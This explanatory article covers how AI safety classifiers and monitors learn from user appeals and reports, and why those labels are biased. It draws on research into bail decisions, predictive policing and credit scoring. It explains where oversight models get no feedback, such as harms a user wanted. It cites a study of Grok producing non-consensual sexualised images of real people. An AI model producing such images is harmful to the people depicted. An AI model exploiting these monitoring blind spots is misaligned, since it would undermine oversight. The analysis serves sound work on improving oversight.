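# Selective labels and biased feedback when AI oversight learns from appeals

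## How an oversight model learns from appeals and reports

AI companies use machine-learning models to monitor and restrict other AI systems and the people who use them. These oversight models make mistakes, and companies can learn about some of them from people who appeal blocked requests or report harmful material that a system let through. A company can turn these complaints into labels (recorded verdicts on single cases) and train the next version of the oversight model on them. But the people who complain are not a random sample of the people affected, and for some errors there is nobody to complain.

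Researchers call the general problem selective labels, a term that Lakkaraju and colleagues coined in 2017 in work on bail decisions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease from ECG recordings, defines it as a problem in which a prior decision determines whether an outcome is available, so labels exist for only a non-random part of the population. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, the records can misstate how accurate a diagnosis is.

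### From a blocked request to a training label

Suppose a pharmacologist asks Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to help modify a drug molecule, and an automated check blocks her request. Anthropic runs these checks on every request to the model and describes the blocks as intentionally broad, especially in biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, after a block a less capable model answers in the same conversation by default, and the user sees a notice that the model has switched. If the pharmacologist thinks the block was wrong, she can use a "Send feedback" option. But she may just read the weaker model's answer and move on, and then Anthropic learns nothing about the block from her.

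Say she does complain. A reviewer compares her request with the rules and concludes that the block was a mistake. That verdict is a label marking the request as harmless. Engineers add the labeled request to the training data and retrain the model, and the new version should let similar requests through.

Anthropic describes these last steps only in outline. It says reports of wrong blocks "help us narrow and improve these safeguards", and its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that user feedback helps guide work that includes fine-tuning to reduce false positives (cases the system blocked although the rule allows them). Under that description, a complaint could become a training example or just point staff to a weak spot. Anthropic also used comments from experts when it rewrote the rules behind its biology check, so complaints are only one input.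 *SafeGPT* (2026), a published design for filtering chatbots inside companies, is more explicit about retraining. It prioritizes feedback on cases where the system was uncertain and uses that feedback in periodic retraining, so mistakes the system made confidently may wait longer for attention. It uses false positives to adjust the detection thresholds and false negatives (cases the system allowed although the rule forbids them) to extend the list of things to detect.

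Strictly, an appeal is a request to have a decision reviewed. The "Send feedback" option is closer to what TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for content moderation staff, calls a disagreement report. The user flags a decision without any promise that someone will re-examine it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers true appeals for actions such as account restrictions. Its *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company may notify the user, may reassess the case on appeal, and will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Both routes begin with a person who objects to a restriction, so they produce the same kind of skewed sample.

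### What counts as a label

The check that stopped the pharmacologist is a safety classifier, a model that decides whether to block a request or response, or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning versions of Claude to detect particular violations. Each label for a safety classifier marks one request or response as harmful or harmless under the rule. Successful appeals supply examples of harmless requests, and confirmed reports supply harmful ones. Mistral AI, a French developer, tells people who report content that it may use the reported input and output to help stop its services from generating such content again.

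A monitor watches accounts, conversations or agents and flags them for action. The label it learns from often applies to a whole account. When Anthropic bans an account, for example over repeated violations of its usage policy, the holder can log in and fill out an appeal form. Reinstatement is a coarser label than a verdict on a single request, because it shows that the reviewer judged the ban wrong but does not by itself show which of several conversations the monitor wrongly flagged.

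A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response, and developers use its scores to train another model. Its labels are comparisons between answers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or signs of satisfaction in what the user does next, rather than appeals. *WildReward* (2026) uses a language model to sort users' replies into five classes, with clear satisfaction ("Perfect answer") at the top. A separate prompt distinguishes refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones, which matters because a user may be equally annoyed by either. Inaction is harder to use as a label because a developer could mistake it for dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who chooses not to copy the answer.

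The main model may refuse a request because of its own training, or a separate classifier may block it. Anthropic distinguishes the two in the data it returns to software developers, and anyone who wants to use a complaint to correct the right model needs to know which one was responsible.

### Which errors produce a complaint

Every decision to block or allow falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmless: the rule allows it | Harmful: the rule forbids it |
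|---|---|---|
| Blocked | False positive. The user can appeal, and a successful appeal gives a label. | Correct block. Some users appeal anyway, and a rejected appeal gives a label. Without an appeal there is none. |
| Allowed | Correct decision. Nobody has a reason to appeal or report, so there is almost never a label. | False negative. A report gives a label if someone notices the harm and can report it. If the user wanted the harmful answer, there is usually no label. |

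Lending has the opposite blind spot. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a microlender's records. Repayment data showed which approved borrowers had defaulted (false negatives) but not which rejected applicants would have repaid (false positives). With appeals, wrongly rejected people come forward, but harm that an AI system allowed leaves the company no record equivalent to a missed payment.

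People do report some false negatives. For example, a user who receives dangerous medical advice may complain, or a relative may. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose reporting systems that could accept reports from people close to users and from others affected by a system. Their open research questions include who is more likely to report and which problems generate reports.

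The hardest case is when the user wanted the harmful answer and the victim is outside the conversation. The user has no reason to report the answer and often has a good reason to keep quiet. The victim may not know the conversation took place.

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured one form of this on the social network X, where users can call the chatbot Grok into a public thread. They collected about 2 million Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and examined roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image. Using an open-source AI model and human annotators, they estimated that about 3% of these, some 1,500 conversations, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. Most of the requests were for edits to an existing picture, such as more revealing clothing. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.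 Grok had done what the user asked in these conversations, so the only person certain to have seen the image had no reason to complain. The estimate also has missing data, because the researchers could not retrieve images for another 1,436 conversations, possibly because users had deleted them or X had removed them. Those conversations may differ from the rest.

Grok on X is a comparatively easy case because its images are public, so a target can at least come across them. Even then, a report may not lead to removal. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals over three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals.

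When someone makes the image with a private chatbot, the victim has to find it elsewhere and work out where it came from. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) explains that this has become harder because a person who discovers a real intimate video can sometimes infer who recorded it, whereas an AI-generated one requires only ordinary photographs. Reporting channels also assume some access. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people without an account can report a ChatGPT conversation, but only if a user has shared it. OpenAI's general form, *Report Content*, requests direct links "where available", which an outside victim will often not have.

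Surveys can show some of what complaints miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The survey could count only people who had found out. Even victims who know may not report it, since most victims of image-based sexual abuse do not go to the police, according to *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026).

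### Three filters between an error and its label

An error must pass three filters to become a correct label: the system's decision, the affected person's choice to come forward, and the reviewer's judgement.

Users can appeal when the system blocks a request, but when it permits one, the only possible complaint is a report. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes the basic version of this problem, in which the data contain the true label Y* when the decision D = 1 and a blank when D = 0. The decision may depend on recorded features X and unrecorded features U, so the blank cases can differ from the labelled ones in ways the data do not show. Retraining then changes the next round of data. If successful appeals lead a company to stop blocking some type of request, those appeals stop too. From then on, only reports could reveal that the company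 had relaxed the rule too far, and some harms are never reported.

Whether a person comes forward depends on notice, effort and expected benefit. OpenAI writes that it "may notify" users of an enforcement action, and it sends the link for appealing a deactivated account in the notification email, so anyone who misses the email has a harder route. TSPA observes that a one-click appeal draws many more users, even when success is unlikely, while a longer form deters people who don't think the outcome is worth the trouble. Others don't appeal because they doubt that anyone will listen. TSPA expects appeals to lean heavily towards decisions that users care about and sincerely think are mistakes, because blatant offenders seldom appeal. This expectation is based on practitioners' experience and may not hold equally for every product.

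The company's final record is the reviewer's judgement, which can be wrong. Moderation teams often review appeals with the same tools and structures as the original decision, which keeps the two consistent but can also repeat the original error. TSPA notes that reviewers can judge an old case under the current policy, so a reversal sometimes means that the rule has changed and the original decision was correct at the time. A complaint may also get no visible response. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, submitted 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form and received one reply within two weeks, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read the other reports, but people who get no reply have little reason to submit another.

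### Notation and three statistical terms

Four symbols describe what happens to blocked cases:

- e is the true share of blocks that are wrong.
- a1 is the appeal rate among wrongly blocked people.
- a0 is the appeal rate among rightly blocked people.
- r is the overturn rate, the share of appeals in which the reviewer reverses the decision.

A company can calculate r and the overall appeal rate from its own records. It cannot calculate e, a1 or a0, because each depends on the truth about people who never appealed. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the company would have two known quantities and three unknowns, and r would equal e only if a1 and a0 were the same. None of the four symbols covers harmful cases that the system allowed.

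How much this matters depends on why labels are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed when analysts can ignore the process that causes gaps in data. The main condition is that the data are missing at random, which, despite the name, allows the gaps to follow a pattern. Van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains that the probability of a gap must be the same within groups defined by the observed data. For example, appeals could meet this condition if business customers appealed more often than free users, but wrongly and rightly blocked people within each group appealed at the same rate.

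Labels are missing not at random when the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself, even among cases that look alike in the data. A toxicologist and a would-be poisoner might type the same question and get the same block, but the toxicologist is more likely to appeal. The propensity, meaning the probability that a case receives a label, is then higher for the wrong block than for the right one. In the notation above, a1 is greater than a0 among cases that look alike in the data. Chatbot ratings raise the same concern. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) states that explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, and assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to give it. The ratings would still be missing at random if this difference disappeared among conversations on the same topic. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing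 Data* (2018) notes that Rubin's condition is untestable, so the observed data cannot show whether the ratings meet it.

Positivity is the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label. If complaints are the only source of labels, it fails for a private conversation in which a user obtains the malware he asked for, because he has no reason to complain and nobody else sees the exchange. The term comes from causal inference, where it concerns the chance of receiving a treatment. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* separates two ways positivity can fail: some combinations are possible but happen to be absent from the data, as when nobody appeals in Icelandic during a particular month, and others cannot occur. More appeals may fill the Icelandic gap, but they will not produce a label for the malware conversation, so any estimate that covers such conversations has to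 extrapolate from other kinds of cases.

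## Bail decisions and police patrols

The selective labels problem got its name from research on bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based partly on the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The court finds out whether a released defendant does either, but it can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

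Suppose a city wants a model that predicts who will miss court. It can train the model only on people whom judges released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) distinguishes two probabilities. The city wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a person with recorded facts X misses a court date (Y = 1), but its data give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among people with those facts whom a judge released (D = 1).

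These probabilities can differ because judges see things that never enter the database. Suppose that, among young men with two earlier arrests, judges tend to release the ones whose families come to the hearing, and that those men nearly always return to court. The database doesn't record whether families came, so the model learns that young men with two earlier arrests are safe to release, and it underrates the risk of the ones who came alone, whom judges tended to jail. If judges were instead reacting to something unrelated to risk, such as a defendant's clothes, the model would not make this error. The city cannot tell from its records which of these is true.

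### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for evaluating a model in spite of the missing outcomes. It relies on the fact that some judges release more people than others. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

1. Find the most lenient judge. Say she hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss court.
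2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. He also hears 100 cases, but he releases only 70 defendants, and 10 of them miss court.
3. Rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the model's risk score and move the riskiest 20 to jail on paper. That leaves 70 releases out of 100 cases, the same as the strict judge.
4. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 70. If 12 of the 20 removed defendants had missed court, 6 missed dates remain.

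At the same release rate, the model's choices lead to 6 missed court dates per 100 cases, compared with 10 for the strict judge's. If only 5 of the 20 removed defendants had missed court, 13 missed dates would remain and the strict judge would have done better.

Contraction only moves people from release to jail, and the court already knows how everyone left in the released group behaved, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. It can therefore work even when judges act on information missing from the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

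The comparison is fair only if the two judges hear similar cases, which in practice means the court assigns cases at random or nearly so. If the court sent its hardest defendants to the strict judge, he would look worse than he is. The judges also have to differ in leniency, and they should affect the outcome only by releasing or jailing people. If the lenient judge also ordered weekly phone reminders, her released defendants might return to court more often because of the reminders.

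Even when these conditions hold, contraction cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90 out of 100 people, because no judge in the example did that. The 10 people the lenient judge jailed also stay in jail throughout the test, so if the model would have released some of them, the result reflects a mixture of her decisions and the model's. The lenient judge's caseload supplies all the outcomes for the model's side of the comparison, and with 100 cases per judge, a gap between 6 and 10 could easily be luck.

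Other researchers have since used the same idea outside bail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* cites a 2022 study of immigration detention that compared strict and lenient practices in this way. It also describes contraction as heuristic and replaces it with a formal method that treats the assigned judge as an instrument, meaning a source of random variation in who gets released.

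### What the New York City study found

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), the same five researchers, used differences between judges in a larger study of New York City. They trained an algorithm on the city's pretrial records and compared its choices with those of the judges. In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

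These are estimates of what would happen under a policy that nobody has tried. The records have no outcomes for defendants whom judges jailed but the simulation releases, so the researchers inferred those outcomes from similar defendants who went free. The inferences could be wrong if judges had good reasons, missing from the records, to jail defendants who looked similar on paper. Kleinberg and colleagues replied with several checks, including comparisons between judges who received cases almost at random. Those comparisons do not require the jailed and released defendants to be alike, but they cover only the range of leniency that the judges showed. They therefore support the direction of the result better than its exact size.

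Another objection is that judges may have aims besides preventing missed court dates. A judge might jail someone who is likely to return to court because she fears he will hurt his partner. An algorithm trained on missed court dates would count that as a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. Kleinberg and colleagues answered that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could do this while reducing racial disparities. This reply works for aims whose outcomes are recorded, but is weaker for others, such as sparing a defendant who may be innocent from losing a job.

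UChicago Crime Lab (2024) addressed both objections using the same New York data. Its report applies a framework by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which tests whether a judge's decisions could come from accurate predictions, even if the judge pursues their own aims and acts on case information that the researchers cannot see. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan analysed 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32% of the city's judges failed this test. So private information and different values probably do not explain everything that Kleinberg and colleagues found. The other judges may be predicting well, or they may be making mistakes that the test is too lenient to detect.

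A more direct solution is to record what the judges saw. *Triage Score* (2026), a study of algorithm-assisted pretrial decisions, uses the full text of police arrest affidavits. Its analysis assumes that, after accounting for these documents and the other recorded facts, no hidden factor affects both the judge's decision and the outcome. The paper calls this plausible because its data include all the information the judges had. It would be hard to claim such complete data for a hearing where the judge also watches the defendant speak.

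### Cases that every judge decides the same way

Contraction relies on cases where judges disagree, but De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at cases where they all agree. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant may be ineligible for release after an arrest for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order. If every judge jails such defendants, positivity fails for this group because there is no lenient judge whose releases would supply the missing outcomes.

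The researchers propose trusting the experts where they all agree. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because the records show that decision for every case. Where the predicted chance of getting a label is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they enter the experts' implied prediction as if it were the true outcome. They can then reweight the rest of the data by standard methods.

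De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and if a call isn't investigated, the county doesn't learn whether the child later goes into out-of-home care. The dataset had 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. The fix changed little on the real data, partly because it applies only when workers are confident in dismissing a call, and they rarely were. The model trained only on investigated calls already gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that workers confidently dismissed.

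The researchers also built a partly artificial version of the data in which workers dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. On this data, the ordinary model failed badly on the dismissed calls. Testing it on investigated calls did not reveal this, because it had learned from those calls. A company that evaluates a safety classifier only on appealed cases could be misled in the same way.

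The fix is only as reliable as the experts' judgment. If they all share a prejudice, the fix adds that prejudice to the training data as if it were correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases for later work.

### Patrols that create their own records

In the bail studies, human judges had produced the data before anyone trained a model. The problem gets worse when a model's own decisions determine what it learns next. The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol.

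PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each area has a background crime rate, and each recorded incident raises the predicted rate there, an effect that fades over time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that the program therefore predicts where crimes will be recorded, which may not be where they happen. Officers who patrol an area find crimes there, and their records raise the next prediction for the same area.

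Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this for drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's 2010 police records and used health survey data to estimate where drug users lived. Recorded drug crimes were far more geographically concentrated than estimated drug use. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added the extra crimes that targeted patrols would discover, the predictions moved even further from the estimated drug use.

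PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime. In Mic's article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, a company representative said that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. This is a fair point about the product, and the Oakland study was a simulation rather than a record of real patrols. But the company also conceded that the problem exists for drug crime. Burglary victims usually call the police, but drug buyers and sellers have no reason to, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers look.

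PredPol's founders later ran their own study in Los Angeles. They found that the overall arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the patrol areas (The Markup, 2021). This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but we can't tell from it whether either was right, because analysts who rely on the same police records could make the same errors.

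### Why the loop runs away

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn model from probability theory. The urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for neighbourhood A and the other for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours represents the model's current estimate of where crime happens. The aim is for each neighbourhood to receive patrols in proportion to its share of crime.

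Suppose neighbourhoods A and B have the same crime rate, and a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in either place. A has 60 of the 100 existing records, and the police divide patrols in proportion to the records. Of the next 100 patrols, 60 go to A and find 6 crimes, while 40 go to B and find 4. The records now stand at 66 and 44, so A still has 60% of them. On average, A's share never moves towards the correct 50%. In any single run, it drifts at first and then settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the police never discover that the two crime rates are the same.

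When the crime rates differ, the model sends too many patrols to the area with more crime. In the table's example, patrols find a crime 10% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. B has two-thirds of the crime, so it should get about 67% of the patrols. Each round has 100 patrols, both areas start with equal records, and the figures are averages. The last column uses a correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

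| Round | Patrols to A and B | Crimes found in A and B | Total records for A and B | B's share of records | B's share with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 and 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 5 and 10 | 15 and 20 | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 43 and 57 | 4.3 and 11.4 | 19.3 and 31.4 | 62% | 57% |
| 3 | 38 and 62 | 3.8 and 12.4 | 23.1 and 43.8 | 65% | 59% |
| 4 | 35 and 65 | 3.5 and 13.1 | 26.5 and 56.9 | 68% | 60% |
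| 5 | 32 and 68 | 3.2 and 13.6 | 29.7 and 70.6 | 70% | 61% |

For the first three rounds the model seems to be learning, as B's share rises toward the correct level. In round 4 the share passes that level and keeps rising, because B gets credit both for having more crime and for having more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%. The same happens even when the crime rates are 10% and 11%, where the correct split would be close to even.

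Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and keep 10%. In B, which gets 10% of patrols, they drop 10% and keep 90%. The extra patrols in A then no longer inflate its numbers. In the example above, B gains two records for every one that A gains, whatever the current patrol split, so B's share climbs slowly towards 67% and stays there. This is a version of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by one divided by its chance of entering the sample.

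Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most drug records, which had 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so a fair split would send 61% of patrols to the first area. The uncorrected urn eventually sent all patrols there, while the corrected one settled near 61%. Without the correction, the results of PredPol's own algorithm varied widely from one run to the next. With it, they stayed around the right split but were still noisy.

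The police can apply this correction without changing the software, since it only filters the data they put in. But they need to know how likely each area was to get a patrol. Every area also needs some chance of getting one, because if patrols to A stop altogether, there will be no patrol data from A to reweight.

### When residents also report crimes

Police also learn about crime from residents' calls, which can come from places with no patrol. These calls weaken the loop but do not end it. Suppose that in the example above the police give equal weight to the crimes they discover and the crimes residents report, and that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, B's share then settles at about 73%, well below 100% but still above the correct 67%.

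Most of the remaining error comes from how discovered crimes enter the data. Ensign and colleagues remove it by filtering only the discovered crimes and giving full weight to reports from the neighbourhood the officer did not visit. In their Oakland simulations, this returned the urn to the right split. PredPol remained prone to runaway feedback, even with many reports in its data, until they applied the correction.

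All of this assumes that residents report crime evenly. Ensign and colleagues say there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in B distrust the police and rarely call, the reports will understate crime in B, and the correction will reproduce that error. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might not work in that case.

### What changes with appeals

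Oversight models that learn from appeals have the same feedback loop, because past blocks shape their next training data just as past patrols shape police records. But the direction can differ, since patrols tend to lead to more patrols, while successful appeals tend to make a classifier block less.

Contraction is harder to apply to AI oversight. A company could randomly assign users to a strict or a lenient version of its classifier, much as a court assigns defendants to judges. But contraction also requires data on what happened after the lenient version let a request through, and harmful answers seldom leave a record the way a missed court date does.

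In bail cases, only the judge's decision hides the outcome, but when a request is blocked, the user's choice not to appeal can hide it a second time.

Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests and 100 of those blocks are wrong. If 30% of the wrongly blocked users appeal, that makes 30 appeals. If 5% of the other 900 appeal, that makes 45 more. Reviewers who never make mistakes would overturn 30 of the 75 appealed blocks, or 40%, although only 10% of all the blocks were wrong. A company that treated the overturn rate as the error rate would think its classifier's blocks were wrong four times as often as they are, and might loosen the classifier too much.

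The weighting used in the policing correction would solve this if the company knew the two appeal rates. Dividing the 30 overturned blocks by 0.30 and the 45 upheld blocks by 0.05 gives the true numbers, 100 and 900. A police department can work out the equivalent weights because it decides where to send its officers, but the company has no such weights because it does not decide who appeals.

Researchers who study courts face the same difficulty. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) examines human rights cases in which a Chamber of seven judges rules first and a Grand Chamber may later reconsider. Most models would treat a Chamber ruling as final if the case went no further. The paper treats it as uncertain, because the Grand Chamber might have disagreed, and compares nine ways of filling in the missing answer. One uses the share of the seven judges who voted for a violation. Others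 assume that the judges who voted a particular way were right. Some methods also assume that the decision to appeal depends only on facts in the dataset, an assumption that the paper says nobody can verify.

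## Loan applicants who were turned down

Lenders have the same gap in their records as bail courts, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid. Many lenders decide with a scorecard, a model that predicts an applicant's chance of default from facts about them. They build the next scorecard from the repayment records of applicants accepted under the current one.

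The gap can be very large. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examined 1,839,397 applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, an American online lender. The company funded 223,102 of them. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports the same pattern for 2012, when 180,903 of 390,644 applications had scores below 660 and none of those led to a loan. Positivity fails for these people because the company's own loans don't show how someone with a score of 600 behaves.

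Even the recorded facts about declined and funded applicants may not be comparable. In Lending Club's records, the amount on a declined application is what the person asked for, but the amount on a funded loan can be a smaller sum that the credit department chose.

### Why wrongful rejections last

Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 20%. Its first scorecard puts seasonal workers at 30% when their true risk is 10%, and shopkeepers at 10% when their true risk is 30%. In the first year, 100 people from each group apply.

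All the shopkeepers get loans and 30 of them default. The retrained scorecard raises their predicted risk to 30%, and the lender stops lending to them, so the mistake causes only one year of losses. None of the seasonal workers gets a loan, so the lender has no repayment data on them and their predicted risk stays at 30%. This can repeat every year, however many seasonal workers apply.

A real scorecard doesn't estimate each group separately, so its prediction for seasonal workers may shift as the lender learns about similar borrowers. That shift could correct the mistake or make it worse. But the lender has no repayments from seasonal workers to correct it with.

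*Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) calls such wrongful rejections self-reinforcing. In the formal model in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021), the lender gains 1 when an accepted applicant repays, loses 1 when an accepted applicant defaults, and gets 0 for every rejection, so its returns don't show whether it turned away a good borrower or a bad one. Correct rejections can also become wrong without the lender noticing. If the shopkeepers' true risk later fell to 10%, the lender in the example would keep rejecting them.

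A scorecard trained on accepted borrowers tends to be too lenient about rejected applicants as a whole, because its training data include too few people who default. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that such a scorecard gave more optimistic scores than one trained on a representative sample of applicants. A scorecard can still be too harsh on seasonal workers even if it is too lenient on average.

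### Guessing the missing outcomes

Credit analysts have long tried to estimate what rejected applicants would have done if they had been given loans, a practice called reject inference. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about people who never got a loan.

In extrapolation, the analyst trains a model on accepted borrowers, uses it to label each rejected applicant as good or bad, and then fits a new model to everyone. This assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts are equally risky. The second model usually resembles the first, because the first produced the new labels.

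Reweighting uses only real outcomes but counts some of them more heavily. The analyst sorts applicants into bands by their chance of acceptance. If a band contains 60 accepted and 40 rejected applicants, each accepted one counts as 100/60, or about 1.67 people. Ensign and colleagues used the same inverse weighting for police patrols. Reweighting assumes that, within a band, the rejected applicants would have repaid as often as the accepted ones. It doesn't work for a band with no accepted applicants, because there are no outcomes to weight.

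Parcelling lets the analyst assume that rejected applicants are riskier. If 10% of accepted borrowers in a score band default, the analyst might guess 15% for the rejected ones and label 15 of every 100 as bad. The quality of the result depends on that guess, which the lender's records can't confirm.

In self-training, a model trained on accepted borrowers labels only the rejected applicants it is most confident about. The analyst adds these to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. This assumes that confident predictions are correct, which is doubtful for applicants unlike anyone in the training data. A wrong label in one round also becomes training data for the next.

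Hand and Henley, the best-known sceptics, concluded in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) that the distribution of rejected applicants can't help with reject inference unless the analyst makes additional assumptions. For example, a lender may know that half of its rejected applicants rent their homes, but it can't work out from that alone how many would have repaid.

Hand and Henley also objected to reweighting when the old scorecard used facts that the new one lacks. Suppose the old scorecard penalised court judgments for debt, and the lender no longer has that information. Among applicants who look alike on the new scorecard, the accepted ones will mostly have clean court records and the rejected ones often won't. Their repayment rates would differ, so the outcomes are missing not at random, and reweighting wrongly applies the accepted applicants' rate to the rejected ones.

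Some methods, including the Heckman model, try to allow for hidden reasons behind a rejection, but they need strong assumptions or extra information. One approach uses a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but has no separate influence on whether the lender accepts the applicant. Bücker re-examined a study he had co-written of 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them. Of those 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted. The study had used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this hardly affected acceptance, but it hardly predicted repayment either. The credit bureau score did predict repayment, but the bank had used it to choose borrowers. Bücker argues that this conflict is inherent when a lender selects people by predicted repayment, because the facts that predict repayment are the ones it uses.

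### Tests on people who all got credit

To check any of these methods, researchers need outcomes for people a lender would normally reject. In 1997 one credit provider accepted almost everyone who applied for a product, to learn about all its applicants. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used the provider's data on 12,208 people, which included what the lender would usually have decided in each case. The study counted an account as bad if it went to debt recovery within 12 months, as about 35% did.

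They trained one model only on people the lender would usually have accepted, about two-thirds of the total, and another on everyone. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad payer as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a test sample of all applicants, the first model scored 0.7818 and the second 0.7837. Even a perfect correction for the missing outcomes could therefore have raised the first model's score by only 0.0019. Reweighting lowered it to 0.7765.

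*Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) had also found only a minimal difference at the lender's usual cutoff. But a stricter lender has more missing outcomes. Crook and Banasik simulated stricter lenders by building an acceptance rule from the Scottish applicants and using it to sort the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants into five equal bands. They then trained models on the safest fifth, the safest two-fifths, and so on. The table shows each model's AUC.

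| Share of applicants accepted | Tested on accepted applicants | Tested on all applicants | Reweighted model, tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| 60% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 80% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 100% | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

The strictest lender's model performs worst of the five when tested on all applicants, but looks best when tested only on the people the lender accepted. Crook and Banasik call this gap "accept analysis delusion". The model's weakness may come partly from its smaller training set, which had only 1,289 cases from the safest fifth of applicants, compared with 6,446 in the full set.

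Reweighting did much more harm when the lender accepted 20% or 40% of applicants than when it accepted 60% or 80%. Extrapolation raised or lowered the share of applicants that the models classified correctly by less than half a percentage point, and Crook and Banasik call extrapolation "both useless and harmless".

Knowing the true share of bad payers among all applicants helped more. When Crook and Banasik used that share to set the cutoff for the strictest lender's model, it classified 72.6% of all applicants correctly, up from 70.2% when they set the cutoff from accepted borrowers alone. The model trained on everyone reached 73.7%. A lender's own records don't contain the true share, but the lender can estimate it better by lending to some people it would usually reject, or by buying credit bureau data on how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business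 leases in which bureau data brought the estimated share of bad cases considerably closer to the truth.

These results come from one product in 1997, and the lender's usual rule involved no staff overrides. Where staff often decide for reasons not recorded in the file, accepted and rejected applicants could differ in ways this test did not cover.

### Loans granted at random

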